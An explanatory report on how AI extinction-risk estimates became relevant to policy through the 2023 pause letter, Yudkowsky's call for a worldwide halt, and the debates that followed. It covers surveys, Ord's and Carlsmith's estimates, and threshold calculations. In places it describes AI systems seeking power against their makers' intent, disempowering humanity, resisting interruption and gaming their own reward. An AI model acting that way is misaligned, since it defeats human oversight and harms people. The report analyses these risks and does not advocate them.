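# How the 2023 pause letters and treaty proposals made high-end AI risk estimates policy-relevant

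## Before 2023: estimates of AI risk with no large decision attached

Since at least 2008, researchers have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster. A person's estimate is half-jokingly called their p(doom). These estimates have always varied widely. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of the machine-learning researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and almost half put it at 10% or more.

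Before 2023, this disagreement had few practical consequences because governments were weighing research grants and modest safety measures, which people could support whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most capable AI models, and proposals for an international agency and a worldwide halt also became public that year. Measures on that scale would be justified if the danger is grave but not if it is slight, so a person's risk estimate could now decide whether they supported them. It is harder to say how much of this change the letters themselves caused.

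In October 2016 the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The report considered the fear that people might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It concluded that the right federal policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fear was justified. It said the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems already apparent and fund some research on longer-term ones.

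The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose staff were among the people most worried about extinction from AI, welcomed the White House report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising". MIRI thought the danger was pressing, yet it was content with the same page of recommendations as a committee that thought the danger was remote. Few numbers could matter more than the probability of human extinction, but hardly any policy depended on it.

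### What the numbers measured

A p(doom) means little unless you know what question was asked. Some questions are about extinction alone, while others are about existential catastrophe, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. The deadline may be 2070 or 2100, or there may be none. Some questions are also conditional on somebody building very capable AI, and the same person should give a higher probability for those than for unconditional ones. Here, a high-end estimate means any estimate of about 10% or more, although a 10% chance this century is a different claim from a 10% chance over all time.

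An early set of figures came from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons built by molecular nanotechnology, and 19% from all causes together. For nuclear war, the medians fell steeply with the death toll, from 30% for a million dead to 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction. For AI, they were 10%, 5% and 5%, perhaps because participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

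Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating these estimates with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they listed several biases that could have skewed the guesses. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also not a representative sample of informed opinion.

Estimates varied a good deal depending on which experts were asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, but those outcomes include much more than extinction. According to the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the estimates for existential catastrophe alone were around 20% among people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields, and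 around 7% among people in ordinary technical research.

Later surveys went directly to technical researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 who could be reached, 352 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median was 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "good", 10% for "bad", and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The last figure means that the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a one-in-twenty chance, not that one researcher in twenty predicted a catastrophe.

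AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace led this work, ran nearly the same survey again in the summer of 2022. It contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 replies, some of them partial. The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5%, the same as six years earlier, but the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. Answers seem to have shifted in the tail, which the median doesn't measure. When Grace (2023) compared the individual answers from both years, the most notable change was a new group of very pessimistic respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the next round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

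Grace and colleagues compared people who replied to their 2016 survey with a sample of those who had not, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. That rules out the most obvious kinds of response bias, but worried people may still have been more likely to answer. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. A different subset was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is close to the same thing, and gave even odds at 122 years. Since a change in wording can move a date by 77 years, the difference between a 5% and an 8% risk estimate deserves little weight.

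In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked one subset of respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%. Another subset was asked only about such catastrophes resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one that contains it. Chance may explain some of the gap, since different people answered each question. AI Impacts also suggested that a specific story is easier to believe than a general one. A separate 2019 survey, with similar but not identical wording, had produced a median of 2%. The typical answer among working researchers before 2023 was therefore between 2% and 10%, depending partly on how the question was worded.

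### Two estimates built from parts

Surveys collect answers without reasons, but two widely read estimates from the early 2020s were published with their reasoning, which shows how much a condition can change an estimate.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next hundred years at one in ten, out of a total of one in six from all causes. He explained the figure in a podcast interview that March (*#72*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020). Ord gave about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future if they did. His p(doom) was therefore 20% if such AI is created and 10% overall. The questions in the researcher surveys assumed that such AI would arrive, so their 5% should be compared with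 Ord's 20%.

Ord warned readers that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objected that a factor of three was remarkably little uncertainty for such a subject. It also objected that the scope of "unaligned" was unclear. The term might cover only an AI that seizes control against its makers' wishes, or it might also cover a dictator with an obedient AI, or a gradual handover of power to machines that nobody decided on. If the one in ten covered only the first of these, the total risk from AI on Ord's view would be higher.

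Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took longer over the job. In April 2021 Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one route to catastrophe into six premises, all to come true by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power would let them do: 65%.
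2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
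6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Assuming the first premise, that the systems become feasible, raises it to about 8%. Carlsmith said that a later deadline would also raise the estimate.

A known objection to long chains of this kind is that they can underestimate the risk. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the answer, and catastrophe might arrive by a path that breaks one of the premises. Carlsmith conceded the second point and called his figure a lower bound. To check the first, he recast the argument in three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he entered the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate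 varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and in May 2022 he added a note that it was now above 10%.

Carlsmith's careful estimate thus crossed the high-end line within thirteen months. The change didn't affect his recommendations because he had made none. At the start, he had set aside the question of what anyone could do to lower the risk.

### The policies on offer

In 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on AI, and MIRI reprinted a sample of the answers about safety and the long term. The sample is a good record of what informed people thought worth asking the government for, and so of how it might have used an estimate of AI risk.

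Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics it called "shovel ready", including how to keep a learning system from resisting interruption and how to stop it from gaming its own reward. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers start early on getting AI to share its users' values. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to learn the habits of computer security researchers, who spend much of their time trying to break what they have built. In one of the bleakest submissions, Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought that general AI had dubious benefits and "ominous consequences", and asked for long-term engagement with its ethics.

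The skeptics made similar requests. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, said most of his colleagues were doubtful about superintelligence and warned against curtailing research over "false perceptions of threat". He also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, saw no quantifiable risk and urged officials to avoid alarming language. He quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute, which would publish the pause letter seven years later. At the time, the institute held that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up wisdom by funding safety research, not to impede technology.

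None of these people asked the government to slow AI down. The closest proposal in the earlier record is in the 2008 conference report, for which Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents what they would tell policymakers about nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement. Some proposed not funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programs to get them into the right hands first.

People with different views of AI risk could agree on funding safety research because it required little of them. Both researcher surveys included a question on whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2016, 48% wanted more and 12% wanted less. In 2022, 69% wanted more, while 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. Many of the researchers who gave it a lower chance must therefore also have wanted more priority for safety research.

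Apart from research funding, the proposals in circulation were mostly for voluntary measures. Laboratories might agree on norms for when to withhold a model from release, write down precautions in advance, as geneticists did for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, or publish less. Physicists had made a similar arrangement around 1940 to keep nuclear results from helping Germany. They sent papers to journals to establish priority, and the journals delayed printing them. Katja Grace included all three ideas in an essay published on December 22, 2022. By then, she had begun to ask why the proposals went no further.

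### Why so few people proposed a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) started from the observation that her own colleagues treated two hard problems differently. People who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, and the difficulty motivated them. But they dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build dangerous AI, because coordinating so many people sounded hopeless. When asked whether to try to slow AI down, they usually answered "of course not" and changed the subject.

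The most common reason she collected for not campaigning to slow AI was the fear of losing a race, since a campaign would mainly slow careful American companies and let less scrupulous developers win. Agreement with every other country seemed out of reach. Many safety researchers had friends in the AI companies and thought that calling for slower progress would betray them, or at least make the companies less willing to listen. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes new technology and the jobs it brings, and thought the attempt would permanently turn AI researchers against safety researchers. Others doubted that regulators could write sensible rules for machines that did not exist yet. Some thought that safety work goes best when dangerous AI is close, so any extra time gained before then would be wasted.

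Other motives were harder to defend publicly. Some people hoped that AI would arrive soon enough to extend their own lives. Some disliked sounding like Luddites, or associated slowing down AI with sabotage. Grace describes a near-taboo on the topic, though she acknowledges that she had seen only her part of a large community.

Her main reply was that such restraint is common. Regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. Nuclear energy and genetically modified food have developed far more slowly than they could have. Human cloning would presumably have some value to a country that pursued it, yet almost none does, even though no treaty forbids it. These cases show that societies hold back valuable technologies, but they are weaker evidence that rival powers would hold back one they believed decisive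 in war, and a skeptic could fairly say that this is the case in dispute.

Grace's essay includes a small model of the race, which is the part that bears most directly on the use of risk estimates. Two players each choose whether to build, and a player who builds spends one unit. A player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. Grace worked through the case where the chance of destruction is 50%, and there each player does best by copying the other. A lone builder expects to lose one unit, so nobody wants to go first. But if the other player is building anyway, a player who joins in loses six units on average, compared with ten for standing aside.

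With the same payoffs, if the probability of doom is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the situation is an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each side does best to match the other, so talking to the other side could help. Above 90%, building is a mistake even against a rival who builds. Grace stressed that she had made the payoffs up and that the real boundaries would lie elsewhere. Even with different payoffs, people who agree on everything except the chance of doom can be in different games.

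She also gave a case in which a low risk estimate did not favor speed. In a more elaborate model, the chance of doom from unaligned AI was only 7%, and the rival was putting all its effort into speed. The best policy was still to put all one's effort into safety, because half of the benefit spilled over to the rival, and losing to a rival with safe AI was better than winning with unsafe AI.

Grace said that about half the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. She did not call for a halt. She tentatively guessed that some attempt to slow AI would be a good idea, but her only firm claim was that people should think about it. Her essay shows that specialists were already reconsidering a slowdown three months before the pause letter, though the idea was not yet publicly discussed as something a government might do.

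### When a disagreement about risk matters

A small calculation shows why the set of options makes such a difference. Its figures are illustrative; nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units. Light rules, such as safety testing and reporting, cost 0.02 units and remove 2% of the risk, so a risk of 50% becomes 49%. A treaty that halts development costs 5 units in lost benefits and enforcement, and halves the risk. A policy's total expected cost is its own cost plus 100 times the remaining probability of catastrophe.

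| Probability of catastrophe with no action | No action | Light rules | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 1.98 | 6.00 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 19.62 | 15.00 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 49.02 | 30.00 |

Take the treaty column away and everyone in the table chooses light rules. The person at 2% gains very little by them and the person at 50% gains about one unit, but both sign. They could argue for years about who is right without affecting the outcome. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information: how much better a decision would turn out if one settled an uncertainty first. If no possible answer would change the choice, the value is zero. That is what the White House committee was saying in 2016 in plainer words, and given the measures then under discussion it had a point. (Light rules do need a risk above 1% to pay for themselves here, so the quarter of researchers who answered zero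 in 2022 would decline even those, unless the rules also help with everyday problems, as the committee thought they would.)

Now put the treaty back. It costs 4.98 units more than light rules and removes a further 48% of the risk, which is worth 48 units multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. The two policies break even where

probability = 4.98 ÷ 48 ≈ 10.4%.

A threshold probability is the risk estimate above which one policy is better than another, given their costs and effects. Here, the treaty is better than light rules only if the risk is above the threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% now favor different policies, because the threshold lies between their estimates.

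Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% want the same treaty, although their estimates are 30 points apart, a wider gap than between 2% and 20%. A disagreement matters when a threshold for supporting the treaty lies between the two estimates, however far apart they are. A threshold near 10% would have split the researchers of 2022 almost evenly, since 48% of them put the risk at 10% or higher.

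The value of resolving the dispute can also be calculated. An official who gives equal weight to a true risk of 2% and one of 50% would act on the average, 26%, and sign the treaty, expecting a total cost of 18 units. If the official learned the true risk first, the expected cost would be 1.98 with light rules if the risk were 2%, and 30 with the treaty if it were 50%, for an average of 15.99. Learning the true risk first is therefore worth about 2 units, or a hundred times the cost of the light rules themselves. This is an upper limit, because real research rarely settles a question completely and may finish too late.

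If an official gives the 2% figure a 90% chance of being right and the 50% figure a 10% chance, the average risk is 6.8% and light rules are the better choice. Knowing the true figure would still be worth about 1.9 units, because the serious error would now be skipping a treaty that the world turned out to need.

The choice of policy depends on the treaty as much as on the risk. If the treaty's downside is 30 units instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 62%. If the downside is still 5 but the treaty removes only a tenth of the risk, because some countries stay out or cheat, the threshold is again about 62%. In either case, the person at 50% goes back to preferring light rules, as the person at 2% does, so their disagreement about the risk again doesn't affect their choice. Two people who both put p(doom) at 30% can also disagree about the treaty if only one of them expects it to work.

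If a treaty raises the risk of catastrophe, no estimate of that risk justifies it. According to the race argument in Grace's list, restraint can raise the risk because reckless actors take the lead when careful ones hold back. If a treaty makes catastrophe a tenth more likely, it raises a 2% risk to 2.2% and a 50% risk to 55%. With catastrophe counted as 100 units of harm and the treaty's other harms as 5, the treaty does 5.2 units of expected harm in the first case and 10 in the second. Someone who believes the race argument therefore has more reason to oppose the treaty the higher their estimate of the risk.

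An estimate can therefore become relevant to policy without changing much. In February 2024, Ord reported in *The Precipice Revisited* that none of his risk estimates, including the one for AI, had changed much since his book. Over the same period, he wrote, existential risk from AI had gone from a speculative academic concern to a major topic in global governance.

Published estimates can mislead in a calculation like this, because the table's first column is the risk if nobody acts, while many published figures forecast what will happen after people respond. Ord says in *The Precipice* that his numbers already allow for humanity responding to the danger, and that he would have given substantially higher ones for business as usual. For all risks together, he compared the course humanity was on to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expected people to take one out in time.

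The difference is big enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the risk is 20% with no action, and a forecaster publishes 10% because they fully expect governments to sign the treaty, which would halve the risk. An official compares the 10% with the 10.4% threshold, concludes that light rules are enough, and drops the treaty, even though the forecast was that low only because it assumed the treaty would be signed. At the correct figure of 20%, the treaty was better by more than four units.

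Carlsmith's estimate also includes some assumptions about policy. He set aside which interventions might help, but he gave his fourth premise only 65% partly because he expected warning signs and some response to them, and he counted on regulation and liability to make unsafe systems less tempting to deploy. The question AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 did not mention policy. Each respondent could assume strict AI regulation or none, and the published medians combine answers made under either assumption.

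## March and April 2023: the call for a six-month pause

In 2016 the Future of Life Institute wanted society to speed up safety research without interfering with technology. Its 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The letter is dated March 22 and became public about a week later, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was probably the most capable model in the world at the time.

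### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute wanted all AI labs to immediately pause the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies could keep selling their existing models. Most AI research could also continue, because only a handful of developers were able to train such systems.

The letter does not say how to measure a system's power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear which systems would count. The Future of Life Institute responded on March 31 in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and pausing all runs above some threshold, but did not propose a figure.

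The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", but it did not explain how anyone would check compliance. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The institute did not specify which governments should act, under what law or for how long.

Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced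 developers to limit the growth of computing power. The institute replied that this point had come.

The letter contains no probabilities. Its first footnote cites Carlsmith's report, whose central estimate had risen above 10% by then, but the institute did not repeat the number. It instead put the burden of proof on developers, arguing that nobody should build powerful systems without good reason to be confident that they will do good and that the dangers can be managed. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could sign on that basis, as could someone who put it at 50%, because both could consider their estimate grounds for reasonable doubt.

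In September 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, argued for the opposite presumption. Since society doesn't pause most new technologies, she said, people who want a pause must show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does an AI Pause make sense?*, 2023). When there is little evidence, the choice between these presumptions can settle whether to pause before anyone has estimated the risk.

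### Who signed, and why

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out, and the institute counted 27,565 by May 5. Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, both signed after advising the institute's staff on the text. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and people added others' names without asking them.

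Andrew Critch and Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, also signed. In 2016, Critch had asked the White House for AI scientists who thought more like security researchers, and MIRI had been content with the White House's modest recommendations. The Future of Life Institute's list of the letter's most prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

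The list of signatories is not a reliable count of people with high-end estimates. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, heard from 37 people and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

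They signed for other reasons. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give cautious companies some cover. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Most of the worries they described were about current or near-term harms, such as convincing falsehoods, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies. The study was a course paper with a small sample, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Still, a quarter of those contacted answered, and their answers are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of a high p(doom). Signing a letter that you expect to start a conversation takes little effort, so a much lower risk is enough to justify a signature than to justify a pause.

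One interviewee did give a threshold. James Koppel, a software researcher who was extremely worried about extinction, argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity, nobody should pursue it. If stopping would remove the whole risk, his rule implies that giving up such AI would be less than a hundredth as bad as extinction. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases might well consider the loss greater than that.

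### Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This report calls that a ban because it has no end date.

Under the proposal, countries would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, then lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They would also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

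Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he meant conventional strikes, and that the allies should carry them out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a partial precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

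Yudkowsky gave no percentage either, but he thought that if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. That is a conditional estimate well above 50%. He also thought that making such an AI safe could take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years of AI research so far. He called a six-month pause better than nothing, though it would supply about one-sixtieth of that time.

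His proposal has much larger downsides than the letter's, so it takes a much higher risk estimate to justify it. Suppose again that a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and that the worldwide halt forgoes benefits worth 10. Suppose enforcement also carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war half as bad as the catastrophe, which adds 5 units of expected harm. Even if the halt worked perfectly, it would be justified only for someone who put the risk of catastrophe above 15%. If it removed 60% of the risk, the threshold would be 25%.

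A six-month pause might cost 0.05 units and remove 1% of the risk, which gives a threshold of 5%. On these invented figures, someone who puts the risk at 2% rejects both policies, someone at 10% wants the pause but rejects the halt, and someone at 50% wants the halt. A low cost isn't enough to justify a pause, however. If the pause removes only a thousandth of the risk, its threshold rises to 50%, and if it removes none, no risk estimate can justify it.

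Yudkowsky's estimate is also conditional on superhuman AI being built. Someone could agree that it would probably kill everyone if built today, but see no reason to risk a war over it now because they expect nobody to build it for fifty years.

### The distraction objection

Yudkowsky thought the institute had been too timid about extinction, but other critics wished it had not raised the subject. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply to the letter on March 31.

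DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which the authors had proposed themselves. But it said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, a criticism Fox Business quoted at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The authors thought that by writing about powerful digital minds, the institute had exaggerated what the systems could do and steered the discussion toward imaginary risks. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. They wanted attention on the companies, which they said were exploiting workers and centralizing power, and they called for regulation that would require transparency and accountability and end exploitative labor practices.

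Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, had a different complaint. Her research argued that AI did not have to reach human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats, because present-day systems could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war.

The institute replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, thought the two camps should join forces against the leading developers, since neither was getting what it wanted. The motives Struckman and Kupiec recorded also suggest that the critics had more in common with many of the letter's signatories than with the people who wrote it.

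None of this quite answers the objection, which is about attention. Two causes can be compatible and still compete for time at the same hearing or space on the same front page. Researchers later tested by experiment whether they do. Bender has continued to make the argument, now mostly against the companies' own warnings. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes those warnings as a way of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labor.

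### Would a pause reduce the risk?

Other critics took the danger seriously, or at least didn't dispute it, but doubted that a pause would help. Their most familiar argument was that rivals would catch up. The investor Bill Ackman said a pause would give "bad guys" time to do so. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* made a commercial version of the argument, pointing out that a ceiling set at GPT-4 would hold back mainly OpenAI while other companies, many of which employed signatories, improved their own products.

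The institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. But in the same FAQ, it admits that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to arrange. This weakens the first answer, because a pause long enough to write the rules might also let a rival close the gap.

The other possible answer is to make sure rivals pause too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the letter in March. By the time he spoke to Analytics India Magazine for *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he thought companies would never stop voluntarily. He thought a company that paused alone would hand the lead to less scrupulous competitors, and he wasn't sure the effect would be positive. He wanted an outside body to have a "pause button" that could stop all the companies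 at once if things started to look much more dangerous.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He said that China had been stricter with its technology companies than the United States had, and that its Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow the party. This is a good reason to expect China to control its own companies, but a weaker reason to expect it to halt state projects, unless Chinese leaders also believe that a superintelligence would escape the state's control. In Grace's model of the race, too, each side's best choice depended on its estimate of the danger.

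Belrose made three further objections in September, one of which was that safety research would suffer. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would have to test its ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, but the most important problems might appear only in stronger ones. Supporters of a pause could reply that researchers had hardly begun to understand the existing models and had plenty to study in six months. When Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4 closely, whether it had developed internal goals, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." The objection is stronger against a ten-year pause. One compromise was to let selected labs exceed the limit under strict conditions if they used the extra computing power for safety experiments.

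Belrose also feared a sudden jump when a pause ended. Chips would keep improving during the pause and companies may keep buying them, so they could train a far larger model as soon as it was over. People in the field call this a compute overhang. If the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, the first run after a two-year pause could be sixteen times the size of the last one before it, and nobody would have studied the models in between. She worried that one or a few AIs might then gain immense power before anyone could respond.

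After six months the same arithmetic gives only a doubling, so the overhang is mainly a problem for longer pauses. A ceiling that rises a little every year could avoid it by releasing the extra capacity gradually. Yudkowsky's plan deals with it by dismantling the clusters and never raising the ceiling.

Finally, Belrose expected a pause to push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Tegmark thought this would be hard to do, because training a leading model takes a huge facility that uses megawatts of power and is visible from space, and very few companies make the chips. But in the same interview he said that a human brain does comparable work on about 20 watts and that AI would eventually need far less hardware. If so, a long pause would become harder to enforce every year, while breaking it would become more dangerous.

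### Similar estimates, opposite policies

Belrose wrote her essay for a debate that began on September 16 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The participants already agreed that AI risk was worth discussing, and they debated whether a pause would reduce it.

David Manheim, who runs a small research institute, ALTER, opened the debate with an outline of how a pause could work. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed that large training runs had to stop, through a multilateral agreement. He worked at MIRI but was speaking only for himself. Belrose thought a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, objected more to a permanent pause than to a short one. He argued that enforcing a permanent pause would take increasingly intrusive global surveillance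 as hardware and algorithms improved.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate, found that participants were arguing about different policies. Some wanted an immediate pause of a few months. Others wanted to pause only once AI was close to dangerous, so that the leading labs could use their head start to work on safety. A third version would last until regulators had a working approval system, and a fourth was a total stop. The overhang objection barely applies to a short pause, and Barnett's fear of a surveillance state applies almost only to a total stop.

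Few of the debaters' arguments depended on a particular p(doom). Belrose and Manheim disagreed about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. No estimate of the risk justifies a policy that raises it, whether that policy is a pause or a treaty.

Later that autumn, Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe wrote an essay for the forum that put the chance that "we all die" at more than 10% unless progress toward human-level AI stopped. They wanted it to stop immediately. They complained that many people in AI safety privately agreed but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building stronger models as long as its safeguards keep up with their measured abilities. They criticized Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who they said had called a moratorium the most extreme version of an extreme position. A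 commenter had understood from a podcast that Amodei's own p(doom) was between 10% and 25%, with no stated deadline or conditions.

On those figures, Leahy and Amodei could have held the same estimate while one campaigned for a halt and the other ran a company that trained frontier models, the most capable of the day. Leahy and Gabe called it lying to hide a belief that AI progress should stop. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who would like a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The commenter had a point, which makes it hard to tell what people believe from the policies they support. A person may support a mild measure because they think the danger is small, because they think a halt would backfire, or because they think nobody will agree to one.

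### No laboratory paused

The six months ended on September 22, 2023, and no major AI lab had stopped training. Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had announced his own AI company in July.

Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because people had kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". He had an obvious reason to say this after his demand had failed, but most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed in April and May, long before the deadline, had not expected a pause either. Grace had also listed the fear of sounding like a Luddite among her colleagues' reasons for avoiding the subject.

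Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the campaign had backfired. He told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*) that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

By the time the six months expired, the Future of Life Institute had moved from requesting a pause to requesting permanent regulatory powers. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for a register of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licenses that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said governments needed the technical and legal ability to halt development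 when it became dangerous, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". He told Axios that the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from companies were "not nearly up to the task", and that a summit planned in Britain for November was now the best hope of slowing AI down.

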